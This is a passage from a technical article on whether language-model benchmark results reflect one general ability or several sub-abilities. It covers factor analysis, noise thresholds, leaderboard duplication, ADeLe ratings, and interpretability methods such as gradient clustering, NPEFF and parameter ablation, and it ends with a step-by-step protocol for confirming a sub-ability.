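This could mean that the time humans need captures most of what makes these tasks hard, but the search was not a strong test. The tasks were all automatically graded and came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they may vary too little. Averaging over four models also hides the differences between models that would reveal a sub-ability. If two models do better than expected on a group of tasks and two do worse by the same amount, the average difference is zero. A search for sub-abilities would need to measure how far each model's result on each task differs from the expected result, then check which tasks have differences that rise and fall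 together across models.

### Rating items in advance

Human completion time is a rating made before any AI model attempts the task. In 2025, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues extended this idea from one rating per task to ratings on 18 scales, in a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The scales describe what an item demands, including several kinds of knowledge, logical and quantitative reasoning, attention, and the ability to model other people's minds. A language model uses written criteria to rate each item on every scale, starting from 0 for no demand.

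Suppose a question rates 4 on scientific knowledge and 1 on logical reasoning. If a model fails this question but passes questions that rate 4 on reasoning and 1 on knowledge, the model probably lacks knowledge. ADeLe uses METR's method with 18 scales instead of one. For each scale, it plots the model's success against the level of demand, and the model's ability is the level at which success falls to 50%. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

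The table below shows how the approaches are related.

| | One ability | Several abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty estimated from scores | Epoch Capabilities Index | Factor analysis, BenchPress, the four-axis index |
| Difficulty rated in advance | METR's time horizon | ADeLe |

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. Plotting each ability against model size gives a separate scaling curve for each. Knowledge depended strongly on size, while training models to reason at length mainly improved abilities such as logical reasoning and abstraction. Beyond a certain size, making ordinary models larger brought only small gains. The ratings also helped predict whether a model would get a particular question right, even on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor hadn't been trained on.

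One criticism of factor analysis is that its factors hold only for the models and tests in the analysis. Correlations change with the range of models, and one unusual group of models can create a factor. A rating of a question's demands doesn't depend on models' results. A question that requires level 3 reasoning still requires it after someone releases a stronger model, so abilities measured in different years stay comparable.

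Ratings could also help distinguish a new ability from a harder test of an old one, which scores alone often can't do. If the items that large models newly solve rate higher on a scale that earlier items already used, they seem to be a harder test of an old ability. If they are the first items to make a substantial demand on another scale, they seem to test a new ability.

A critic could reply that this answer depends on choosing the right scales, so the method presupposes the abilities it claims to measure. Anyone can write criteria for a scale, rate items on it and draw a curve. A scale for question length in words would also give each model a level at which its success rate falls to half, but that level wouldn't be an ability in any useful sense. Two scales with different names could measure the same skill, and a skill without a scale can't appear in the profile. The ratings may also reflect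 an item's wording rather than what a model has to do to solve it.

Decompositions also have a statistical problem, because hard questions often make several demands at once. If every question that requires a lot of knowledge also requires a lot of reasoning, the two ability curves will look alike, and we can't tell from the ratings which demand caused the failures. Separating the two requires questions that are high on one scale and low on the other.

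Ratings and factors can therefore check each other. If models' abilities on two scales always rise and fall together, there is little reason to treat the scales as separate. If a factor analysis of what the ratings fail to predict finds a group of items whose results rise and fall together, the list of scales may be missing a skill. The bAbI puzzles show why both are useful, since they would presumably all have had similar ratings for deduction, yet their results grouped by the animal in the answer.

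### When one number is enough

A single capability score works well for tracking whether progress is speeding up, comparing models that have no benchmarks in common, and roughly predicting how a model will do on an ordinary benchmark. The ECI is usually the better choice for these purposes, because a decomposition's small gain in accuracy rarely justifies axes that change with the choice of data or priors.

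A single capability index can't show what a model is unusually good or bad at, or whether two skills appear at different scales. The formula gives each benchmark its own difficulty, so scores on different benchmarks can start to rise at different values of the index, but the order is the same for every model. If a model passes a hard benchmark and fails an easier one, both results appear only as prediction errors.

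Those errors can matter a lot even if correcting them hardly improves the average. Suppose we test 100 models on 100 benchmarks, and general capability explains 80% of the variance in each benchmark. On 98 of them, the other 20% is noise. The remaining two also require a rare skill, which explains another 15% of the variance in their scores. Adding a second dimension for this skill reduces the unexplained variance on those two benchmarks from 20% to 5%, but the average across all 100 falls only from 20% to 19.7%. The median error, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos use, would hardly change.

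A factor analysis of the whole table would probably miss the skill too. With the general factor removed, the rare skill has an eigenvalue of 0.35, while noise alone can produce eigenvalues of up to about 0.8 in a table of this size. If 20 benchmarks needed the skill instead of two, its eigenvalue would be about 3, and parallel analysis would easily detect it. How much a skill improves the average prediction and whether a decomposition finds it therefore both depend on how many tests need the skill, not on how important it is.

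Some existing benchmarks may measure abilities that a single capability curve would miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark in their table with the other benchmark that best predicted it. The median absolute correlation was 0.97, although some pairs had as few as five models in common. The lowest was 0.62, for a suite of safety tests, followed by 0.68 for a test of finding information in long conversations. Someone could watch an index based mostly on mathematics, coding and knowledge rise for years and learn little about performance on either. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a rare and dangerous skill would learn more from writing 20 new tests of that skill than from adding another dimension to existing scores.

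## Which models, and how many, are needed for a reliable result?

Even a table of random numbers has a largest principal component, and in a small table it can look important. If n models take k tests and every score is independent noise, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix reach up to about

(1 + √(k/n))²

This limit is called the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. For a table of that size, the limit is 3.9, so chance alone can produce a component that explains 14% of the variance. For 4,000 models and 500 items, the limit is 1.8, or 0.4% of the variance.

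The formula assumes that the models are independent draws from one population and that the table is large. In small tables, the largest noise eigenvalue is usually slightly below the threshold the formula gives. Parallel analysis estimates the same threshold by shuffling the real scores.

### What a small population hides

A real sub-ability also has to stand out from the noise. Suppose m of the k tests need it, any two of those tests correlate at r, and everything else is noise. The true eigenvalue of their shared component is 1 + (m − 1)·r. Random-matrix theory shows that it separates from the noise only if it exceeds 1 + √(k/n), which means

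(m − 1)·r > √(k/n)

Single items are noisy, so r might be only 0.10. In a 500-item test, a sub-ability would then need at least 43 items to be detectable with 29 models, 24 items with 100 models and 5 items with 4,000 models.

A factor can pass this threshold and still have inaccurate loadings. In a table of 29 models and 27 tasks, four tasks that correlate at 0.5 with one another have a true eigenvalue of 2.5, above the threshold of 1.96. But the estimated component would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with the true one, so an analyst could detect the factor but be wrong about which tasks belong to it.

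Item-level tables often have far more items than models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports four factors in MMLU-Pro that cut across school subjects, including one for multi-step quantitative problems and one for factual recall. Its MMLU-Pro data cover 72 models and 1,000 items, and noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to 22 in a table of that size. The quantitative factor has some outside support, because scores on its 100 highest-loading items correlated with scores on two other benchmarks of difficult science and mathematics. The recall factor was less closely related to those benchmarks, as expected.

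### Effective dimensions are not abilities

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, summarizes the eigenvalues λ of a correlation matrix with a single number, the effective dimensionality:

k² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_k²)

This equals 1 if one component explains all the variance, and k if the tests are uncorrelated. In three sets of public leaderboard data, it was between 1.9 and 2.6 when calculated from all the models, and between 2.9 and 4.8 when calculated from the better-scoring half.

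Effective dimensionality can exceed the number of abilities, so these figures are not a lower bound on that number. For k benchmarks that all correlate with each other at r, the formula becomes k / (1 + (k − 1)·r²). Twelve benchmarks that share a single ability and correlate at 0.37 have an effective dimensionality of 4.8, the same as the better half of the models in Wang's 12-benchmark set. If they correlate at 0.65, it is 2.1, which matches that set's full population. The better models cover a narrower range of ability, and this alone could explain the difference between 4.8 and 2.1. Wang also defines a version that counts only eigenvalues above the noise edge, which would give 1 in this example, and reports that the results are robust to that correction. This robustness is better evidence for several dimensions than the headline figures are.

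Estimates of the true number of capability dimensions ranged from 6 to 184 across three methods. In Wang's theory, the share of the variation in capability that a set of benchmarks captures is, on average, the set's effective dimensionality divided by the true number of dimensions. This assumes that scores respond linearly to the underlying capabilities and that the benchmarks point in random directions in the space of those capabilities. With an effective dimensionality of 4.8, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 80%. A table of scores therefore gives very little information about abilities that none of its tests require.

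The effective dimensionality became stable once Wang included about 100 models. With only 19 models from LiveBench, another leaderboard, the estimate was 4.74, which is outside its own bootstrap interval of 3.10 to 4.60. This is probably because a bootstrap draws models with replacement, so each sample repeats some models and omits others. With fewer distinct models, the tests correlate more by chance, which lowers the estimate.

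### Four thousand entries, far fewer models

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies of a popular base model, merges that average the parameters of several models, or quantized versions that store the same parameters less precisely. Hardy and colleagues call this duplication pseudo-replication. Models with different bases can also resemble each other because their developers used the same training data.

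Suppose 4,000 entries are really 200 distinct models, each in 20 nearly identical versions. Any chance pattern among the 200 models repeats 20 times. For 500 items, the noise edge is 6.7 instead of 1.8, so an analyst who counts 4,000 models will accept factors that are only noise. Ordinary parallel analysis also sets its threshold too low, because shuffling each column separately breaks up the groups of copies. Shuffling each group as a unit would keep the copies aligned and give a more realistic threshold.

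Copies also give some model families more weight. If a quarter of the entries come from one base model that handles a particular answer format badly, items in that format will correlate across the leaderboard and may look like a sub-ability.

Removing related models has had only modest effects on broad summaries of the results. When Wang reduced the 12-benchmark set to 96 model families, the effective dimensionality of the better half fell from 4.80 to 4.33. In the MMLU-Pro analysis, estimates of item difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable in a check that used 122 models and left out one developer at a time. Neither check shows whether a small factor would remain, since such a factor could come entirely from one family. Ilić and Gignac were more cautious and removed near-copies of models before their analysis.

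### The Open LLM Leaderboard study

Hardy and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure these problems. They used 4,287 entries submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025, with about 88 million responses to roughly 20,700 items from six benchmarks. Fitting every item at once was impractical, so they repeatedly fitted random samples of items and combined the results.

They first compared six factor structures, including one general factor, six separate benchmark factors, and a bifactor model with both. They preferred the bifactor model because it fitted well and predicted held-out answers accurately without being the most flexible. Its RMSEA was good (0.05), but its comparative fit index was only 0.80, when 0.95 or more usually counts as good, and its residual index was too high (0.12). They also reassigned items to benchmarks at random and found that flexible structures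 could still fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures its own skill.

To look for local dependence, they estimated how strongly each pair of items still correlated after accounting for the factors. Some pairs remained correlated under all six structures. Something the factors don't represent, such as a common format or an overlapping skill, must influence models' answers to both items in these pairs.

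Hardy and colleagues then divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4%, and its type of deployment or tuning for 2%. The "contributor" label comes from the leaderboard's metadata and also reflects training data, methods and documentation, so the 9% doesn't measure the effect of who submitted a model. Hardy and colleagues describe the 9% as a share of rank-relevant variance, but the total includes the 43% from benchmark difficulty, which can't change how models rank. Without that 43%, the contributor's share is about 15%.

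The effect of model size on raw scores also varied with context. Its reliability, defined as

(average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slope between contexts)

was 0.53. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds 10 points on average, this means that the slope has a standard deviation of about 9 points between contexts. With a normal distribution, larger models would do worse in about one context in seven.

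The stability figure was 0.97 for the general factor, compared with 0.53 for the raw slopes. Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different kinds of stability, and Hardy and colleagues warn that they aren't directly exchangeable. The 0.53 reflects differences in how strongly benchmarks respond to model size, which can't arise with a single general factor. About half of the instability in the raw slopes involved the benchmark, and leaving that half out would raise 0.53 to about 0.70. The 0.97 also comes from a model that adjusts for contributor and tuning, and it reflects how much the slope varied between bootstrap samples.

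The same analysis gave a size slope for each benchmark's own factor, after accounting for the general one.

| Factor | Slope per tenfold increase in size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
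| IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

After accounting for the general factor, only the knowledge factor clearly grows with model size. The instruction-following factor depends mainly on tuning, with an effect of 1.82 for models that use a chat template. This is some evidence that different abilities depend on different parts of a model's development. But a slope near zero doesn't rule out sub-abilities that appear at different sizes, because a straight-line fit can hide them and a benchmark may mix several. Four of the six benchmark factors had reliabilities below 0.30 in held-out data, partly because each sample contained few items.

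Adjusting for contributor, tuning and the other factors changed the top of the leaderboard most. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Their data cover one collection of open models and six benchmarks, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They also acknowledge that bifactor models can exaggerate the general factor in data on people, and that nobody has studied whether this happens with language models.

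### Problems that more models don't solve

Testing more models reduces noise, but it can make other errors easier to mistake for abilities. Suppose a test of 500 items contains ten reworded versions of one question, and the results on them correlate at 0.4. In the detection formula, (m − 1)·r is then 3.6. That is below the threshold of 4.2 for 29 models, so a study of that size would miss the group. The threshold for 4,000 models is only 0.35, so the larger study would find a clear factor that represents a single question.

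Factor analysis also assumes that a column of scores measures the same thing for every model, and correlations can fail to show when this assumption is false. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021) gives an example in which some people answer items that depend on one factor, while others answer items that depend on a second, unrelated factor. As long as each person's items all depend on the same factor, the correlations are identical to those from a single factor. If the two kinds of item are instead mixed at random within each person's test, the correlations fall by half. The same problem could arise on a leaderboard where some developers run every benchmark with tools and others run every benchmark without them. If scores depend on tool use in the first group and recall in the second, the table can still show a single factor, with a different meaning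 for each group.

Missing results distort the correlations between tests when a model's ability affects which results are missing. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8, but evaluators run the harder one only on models that score above average on the easier one. Among the models with both scores, the correlation is about 0.63, which makes the tests look more distinct than they are. Selective reporting by developers can also raise or lower correlations.

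Estimating an entry scale requires models close to that scale. If only three of 100 models have a skill, it may still produce a factor, but that factor will also reflect anything else unusual about those three. Variation between training runs makes the estimate less certain. Suppose each run either has a skill or lacks it, and the share of runs that have it follows a logistic curve with a slope of 4 per tenfold increase in compute. Ten runs at the entry scale then locate it to within about 45% in compute (one standard error). With forty runs the error falls to about 20%, and with a single run it is about a factor of three.

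Leaked test items can look like a new ability. Suppose 30 of 500 items have leaked and a fifth of the models were trained on them. Those models pass the leaked items 95% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. The leaked items then correlate with each other at 0.19, which is enough to form a detectable factor even with 29 models. If the newest and largest models are the ones trained on the leaked items, the factor will seem to appear late in scaling. Training aimed at a test's format or subject can have a similar effect, though it may also teach a real skill.

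The table lists these sampling assumptions. A reliable result also requires curves of the right shape, to prevent difficulty factors, and tensors have to meet special conditions.

| Assumption | How it fails | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough models for the number of tests | Few models answer many items | Eigenvalues are near the noise edge, or loadings differ between random halves of the models | Add distinct models, or group items before seeing the results |
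| Independent models | Entries share a base model or training data | A factor disappears without one family | Keep one model per family, and resample whole families |
| Local independence | Items share a passage, template or answer | Pairs of items still correlate after fitting the factors | Score related items as one unit |
| Same test and scoring for every model | Prompts, tools or scoring methods differ | Loadings or average scores differ between setups, though sometimes nothing shows | Use one setup, or analyse each separately |
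| Missing results unrelated to ability | Weak models skip hard tests, or developers omit poor scores | Models with missing scores differ on other tests | Run the missing tests on a random sample of models |
| Enough models near each entry scale | Model sizes are far apart, with one run each | Two or three models determine a factor | Train more sizes and seeds around the transition |
| No leaked items or training aimed at the test | Test items or close imitations enter the training data | Scores fall on newly written items of the same kind | Use new or private items |

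### Why item-level results are hard to get

Most of these checks need every model's result on every item. Each evaluation already produces these results, so releasing them doesn't require running the models again. But publications and leaderboards reward average scores, and evaluators who keep the item-level results store them in different formats. Each research group then has to collect and clean the data itself, and maintaining a common collection is too much work for any one group.

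*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for publishing item-level results as standard practice wherever law and ethics allow. Each release would include the items, the models' responses and scores, and the test conditions, all in a common format. Recording the conditions would help analysts check whether every model was given the same test. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

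The main objection to publishing test items is that they can leak into training data. In *Position*, an earlier version of the proposal, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) respond to a 2023 recommendation to encrypt test data or restrict access to it. They argue that secrecy favors those who already have the data, and that openness helps outsiders detect contamination. Their argument is stronger for old benchmarks than for new ones, where publishing the questions could ruin the test. The later version allows private items, access for verified researchers and release after a delay.

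Evaluators could also publish the response matrix immediately, with a code in place of each question. This would let others count factors and check for related models without seeing the test, but they couldn't interpret the factors from the coded matrix alone, as the bAbI clusters show.

Even with open data, the number of models is a limitation. Each dataset in OpenEval has results from 11 to 252 models, many of them probably related. For a test of 500 items, a component that is only noise could account for 1.2% of the variance with 252 independent models, and 12% with 11.

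## How can a proposed sub-ability be confirmed?

A factor describes how results vary across a population of models. It doesn't show that any one model contains a mechanism, meaning a set of parameters that does a particular job. Suppose every model translates with one set of parameters and writes code with another. If developers who collect more foreign-language text also tend to collect more code, translation and coding items will load on the same factor, even though disabling a model's translation parameters would leave its coding intact. A mechanism can also exist without producing a factor, as when every model has a mechanism for negation that works equally well.

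Linking a factor to a mechanism requires evidence from inside individual models. The items in the group should depend on the same parameters, and disabling those parameters should lower performance on these items much more than on others. Kearns's third factor, which loads on tasks such as following a series of swaps, is a good test case because it could reflect either skill at tracking changes or just the difficulty of the tasks.

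### Clustering predictions by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on a token is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the effect of a small change in that parameter on the loss. Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same parameters for two predictions, the two gradients should point in similar directions. They applied this idea to the smallest Pythia model in four steps:

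1. Choose 10,000 test tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%. They left out tokens that the model could copy from a repeated phrase, because these are very common and the method grouped them badly.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and rescale it to length 1. They excluded the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers, since these may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between.
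3. Convert the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups. Their examples come from a run with 400 groups.

Many of the clusters were coherent, though not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. A few were more abstract, such as one containing many different numbers that each continued a number sequence. In a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases like "a few moments later".

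Under the quantization hypotheses, skill frequencies follow a power law, so the researchers checked whether the cluster sizes did too. From the scaling exponent of 0.083, they expected size to fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This supports the hypotheses only weakly, because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to scaling exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the number of parameters could then cut the excess loss by anything from 3% to 26%. In a control experiment on the parity task, the method gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. The sample also included only tokens that the model predicted confidently, so the cluster sizes may not match how often text in general needs each skill.

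Gradient clustering assumes that each token depends on one skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call likely unrealistic. Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the data contain any. Most seriously, tokens with the same answer can have similar gradients simply because the error signal starts from the same output, so a gradient analysis of the bAbI puzzles could easily group them by animal, as factor analysis did.

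A newer method seems less prone to this problem. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, vary a model's parameters slightly around their trained values. They measure how closely changes in each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) follow changes in the loss on a given token, and group tokens with similar measurements across the heads into clusters. Using 780,000 tokens and a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, they found 510 clusters. Full stops that end a sentence and full stops used as decimal points fell into different clusters, as did asterisks for multiplication and for formatting, so the clusters reflect more than which token is being predicted.

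Half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But all these models belong to the Pythia family, so the agreement could reflect their shared training data.

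### Projecting the loss onto directions in parameter space

Most tokens improve at several points in training, and gradient clustering can put each token in only one group. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate the gains behind a single token by dividing each change in its loss among directions in parameter space. Between two checkpoints, the part of the change that belongs to direction b is approximately

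(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the model moved along b)

Suppose the model moves 0.2 along one direction, where the slope is −0.5, and 0.1 along another, where the slope is 0.6. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.06. The ordinary loss falls by only 0.04, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction. The researchers add a small correction for curvature, then sum the contributions over training to get a projected loss curve for each token and direction.

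They chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, with each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They dropped directions along which the average projected loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they took the tokens whose projected loss fell and clustered their curves. One token can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions.

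In the first experiment, a small transformer learned to add two three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position, but it didn't separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. Clustering the projected curves did both. The table shows the highest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters whose main change came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

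| Curves clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters that change late |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.51 | 0% |
| Loss change due to single parameters | 0.79 | 2% |
| Projected loss, random directions | 0.90 | 3% |
| Projected loss, high-curvature directions | 0.97 | 36% |

The 0.51 score is no better than chance. If the numbers are random, about half of all hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster of hundreds digits would score about 0.50 without any information about carrying. Part of the improvement in the other rows could come from picking the best of many clusterings, one for each direction. Random directions reached 0.90, so the choice of direction matters little for finding carries, though it matters much more for finding late changes.

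Those late changes may be gradual, though, because the formula dates each change to the point where the curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point.

The second experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Clustering the ordinary loss found one fairly simple skill, completing nouns made of several tokens. Clustering the projected loss found more specific groups, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. Of 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical label. This count would mean more if we knew how often random groups of tokens also fit one.

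The method assumes that learning a skill moves the model along a fixed straight line in parameter space. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one of their directions could mix several concepts. As with factor rotation, different sets of directions can divide the same total change differently, so two large projected changes that cancel out might exist only because of the chosen directions. The evidence would be stronger if a cluster reappeared with several sets of directions and in several training runs. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, and both models were small.

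### Several components for one example

*Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) also allows several skills to contribute to one prediction. Its method, NPEFF, uses the gradients for all possible answers to an example instead of the gradient for one answer. It weights these gradients by the answers' probabilities and combines them into the example's Fisher information matrix F, which has one row and one column per parameter. A small change δ in the parameters changes the model's predictions on that example by about ½·δᵀFδ.

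NPEFF approximates the matrix for example i as

F_i ≈ w_i1·h_1h_1ᵀ + w_i2·h_2h_2ᵀ + … + w_iC·h_Ch_Cᵀ

All examples share the same C components. Each h is a direction in parameter space, and the non-negative weight w_ij measures how much example i depends on component j. This is a CP decomposition of an examples × parameters × parameters tensor, with the same profile on both parameter axes.

A model with two parameters shows how NPEFF differs from clustering. Suppose predictions on one example are sensitive only to the first parameter, with a Fisher value of 4, and predictions on another are sensitive only to the second, with a value of 1. A third example's Fisher matrix has 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. NPEFF can describe all three examples with one component per parameter, giving the third example weights of 2 and 3. A clustering method would have to group the third example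 with one of the others or put it in its own group.

Real Fisher matrices are far too large to store, so the researchers compress the gradients with random projections that roughly preserve the angles between them. They applied NPEFF to a 360-million-parameter model on four tasks. The top examples for one component were questions about losing weight quickly, and those for another were questions about the year a famous person died. In a study of two of the tasks, human judges saw a possible or definite theme in 78% and 90% of the components, but in only 3% and 1% of random groups. However, the questions about deaths also share most of their wording, so a method that only grouped similar texts would do well on this test.

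Some components track the correct label rather than the model's answer. On a task of identifying what a user wants, the 16 top examples for 20.5% of the components all had the same correct label, even though the model's answers to them differed. None of the gradient clusters had this property. On a sentiment task, a simple classifier built from the components that tracked the correct labels was right 89% of the time, while the model itself was right 64% of the time without worked examples in its prompt. A model can therefore contain useful information that its answers don't yet reflect, and a sub-ability may exist in a model below the entry scale that its scores suggest.

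Matena and Raffel also moved the model's parameters along a component's direction. On average, this changed predictions on the component's top examples 12 to 45 times as much as predictions on random examples, depending on the task. They take this as evidence that the components are causally important. But the result follows partly from how the components are constructed. By the formulas above, moving along h_1 should have the largest effect on examples with a large weight on component 1, and those were the examples they tested. A fairer test would use new examples chosen because they require the supposed skill. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that their results don't prove that the model implements particular algorithms.

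NPEFF also does not determine how many skills there are. Reconstruction of held-out examples kept improving as components were added, up to 2,048 components, the largest number tested, and general components tended to split into more specific ones. Different random starting points gave broadly similar components, which rules out some accidents of fitting, but the components could still group examples by wording rather than by skill.

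### Disabling the parameters behind a skill

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, start from named abilities instead of searching for unknown ones. They chose ten, including deduction, spatial reasoning and recall of facts, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then scored the importance of every parameter to an ability by multiplying its value by its gradient on those questions and ignoring the sign. Setting the top 1.024% of parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero gave a version of the model that should lack the ability. They measured the effect on a benchmark as

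(original score − new score) / (original score − chance score)

If a model's score on a four-option benchmark falls from 85% to 70%, the impact is 15/60, or 0.25.

On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, removing the parameters for factual recall and for understanding relationships had the largest effects, while removing those for quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks require mixtures of abilities that aren't clear from their labels. Alternatively, the removed parameters may also have supported other abilities required for GSM8K.

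To tell these apart, a researcher would look for a double dissociation. For the swap-tracking factor, they would compare questions that need tracking with equally hard questions that need factual recall. Suppose each question has four options and the model gets 80% of each set right. Removing the tracking parameters should lower the tracking score much more than the recall score, for example to 45% and 78%, which are impacts of 0.64 and 0.04. Removing the recall parameters should do the reverse. If both removals mainly lower the score on the same set, that set may just be more sensitive to removing parameters.

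### New items, and where to get ideas for them

Writing new test items takes less work than studying a model's parameters, and it is often a stricter test of a proposed sub-ability. The items should separate the supposed skill from whatever usually accompanies it. For swap tracking, one version of a story could ask who has the red ball after seven swaps, and another could include the same swaps but ask about a ball that never changed hands. Both versions have the same length, names and format, but only the first requires the model to keep track of changes. If the factor represents tracking, then among models of similar overall ability, a model's score on the factor should predict its performance on the first version much better than on the second. Making the second version harder in some other way, such as with more obscure vocabulary, would help rule out difficulty as the explanation.

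Analysts who guess what a group of items has in common can miss the real pattern. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates the search for contexts in which one model predicts text better than another. It represents each word in a large text collection with 768 numbers for its meaning and context, plus the probabilities the two models assigned to it. A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from these numbers. The researchers keep the features whose most typical words show a clear difference between the two models. Another language model describes what those words have in common, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

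One study compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words from six sources. The 13-billion-parameter versions were better than the 7-billion ones at dialect and non-standard spelling, among other things. Average scores often hid such differences. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted the text worse overall than the base version, but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. The 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models had almost identical average scores but differed on many features.

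BehaviorBox could therefore compare models just below and just above a proposed entry scale, or two models that tie on a general index. But many of its features concern tabs, quotation marks and other formatting, and probably reflect how developers prepared their training data more than any skill. The method also searches thousands of features for differences, so some of the differences it finds will be due to chance. To check this, Tjuatja and Neubig let two models write freely and tested whether each produced certain strings more often, as the features implied. Six of eight predictions were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only three would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Tjuatja and Neubig describe BehaviorBox as a tool for generating hypotheses, which an analyst could then test with new items.

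### Unseen families and missing data

If a factor reflects a skill rather than a quirk of the original models, it should also help predict the results of a model family that wasn't used to find it. To test this, an analyst would keep the loadings from the original population, estimate each new model's general ability and sub-ability from half of the items, and check whether adding the sub-ability improves predictions for the other half. The new family's entry scale can differ from that of the original models because it depends on the training recipe.

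The most direct test of where a skill comes from would be to train models without the text that teaches it. For swap tracking, a developer could train two sets of small models on the same data, but replace stories and puzzles in which objects change hands with unrelated text for one set. If those stories and puzzles teach the skill, the models trained without them should do worse on the tracking items and about equally well on control items. Each set would need several random seeds, because Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size can learn a skill at very different times.

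Removing only part of the relevant text would give a more precise prediction. In the quantization model, a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples that use it. Removing half of the examples should therefore double the training data needed to learn the skill, and removing three quarters should quadruple it. Finding the relevant text is the hard part, because recipes and computer programs also describe objects whose state changes. A network might learn to track swaps from them even after every story about swaps is removed.

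### A protocol

The steps below start with the tests that take the least work. Before the second step, the analyst should write down what the skill is, which items need it and how large an effect to expect.

1. **Find the group in the response matrix.** Use distinct models, allow for differences in difficulty, and repeat the analysis in two separate halves of the population. It counts against the sub-ability if the group disappears in one half or without one model family, or if data simulated from a single ability produce an equally strong group.
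2. **Look for models that break the usual order.** If hard passes combined with easy failures are no more common than luck predicts, a single ability is enough to explain the results.
3. **Write new items.** The hypothesis is in trouble if results on them don't rise and fall with the original group, or if control items with the same format and difficulty fit the group just as well.
4. **Test an unseen model family.** A sub-ability that adds nothing to predictions based on general ability may be a peculiarity of the original population.
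5. **Compare the items inside one model.** Use NPEFF or gradient similarity, with controls matched for wording, answer and difficulty. The items should resemble each other more than they resemble the controls. If they don't, the evidence for a shared mechanism is weak.
6. **Disable the parameters.** Choose them using one set of items and measure the damage on another. Equal damage to the control items, or similar damage from removing other parameters of equal importance, counts against a separate mechanism.
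7. **Remove the relevant training data.** If the skill still appears at the same scale in several training runs, either the removed text didn't teach it or the analyst has misidentified the skill.

Some of these failures matter more than others. Failing the third step is nearly enough to reject a proposed sub-ability, because a supposed skill that doesn't help with new items that need it only describes the old ones. Failing the fifth is less serious, since similar gradients are a crude sign of a shared mechanism and different models may solve the same items in different ways. A factor that fails the fifth step could still be useful for predicting scores, but an analyst shouldn't describe it as a mechanism that models acquire at a certain scale.
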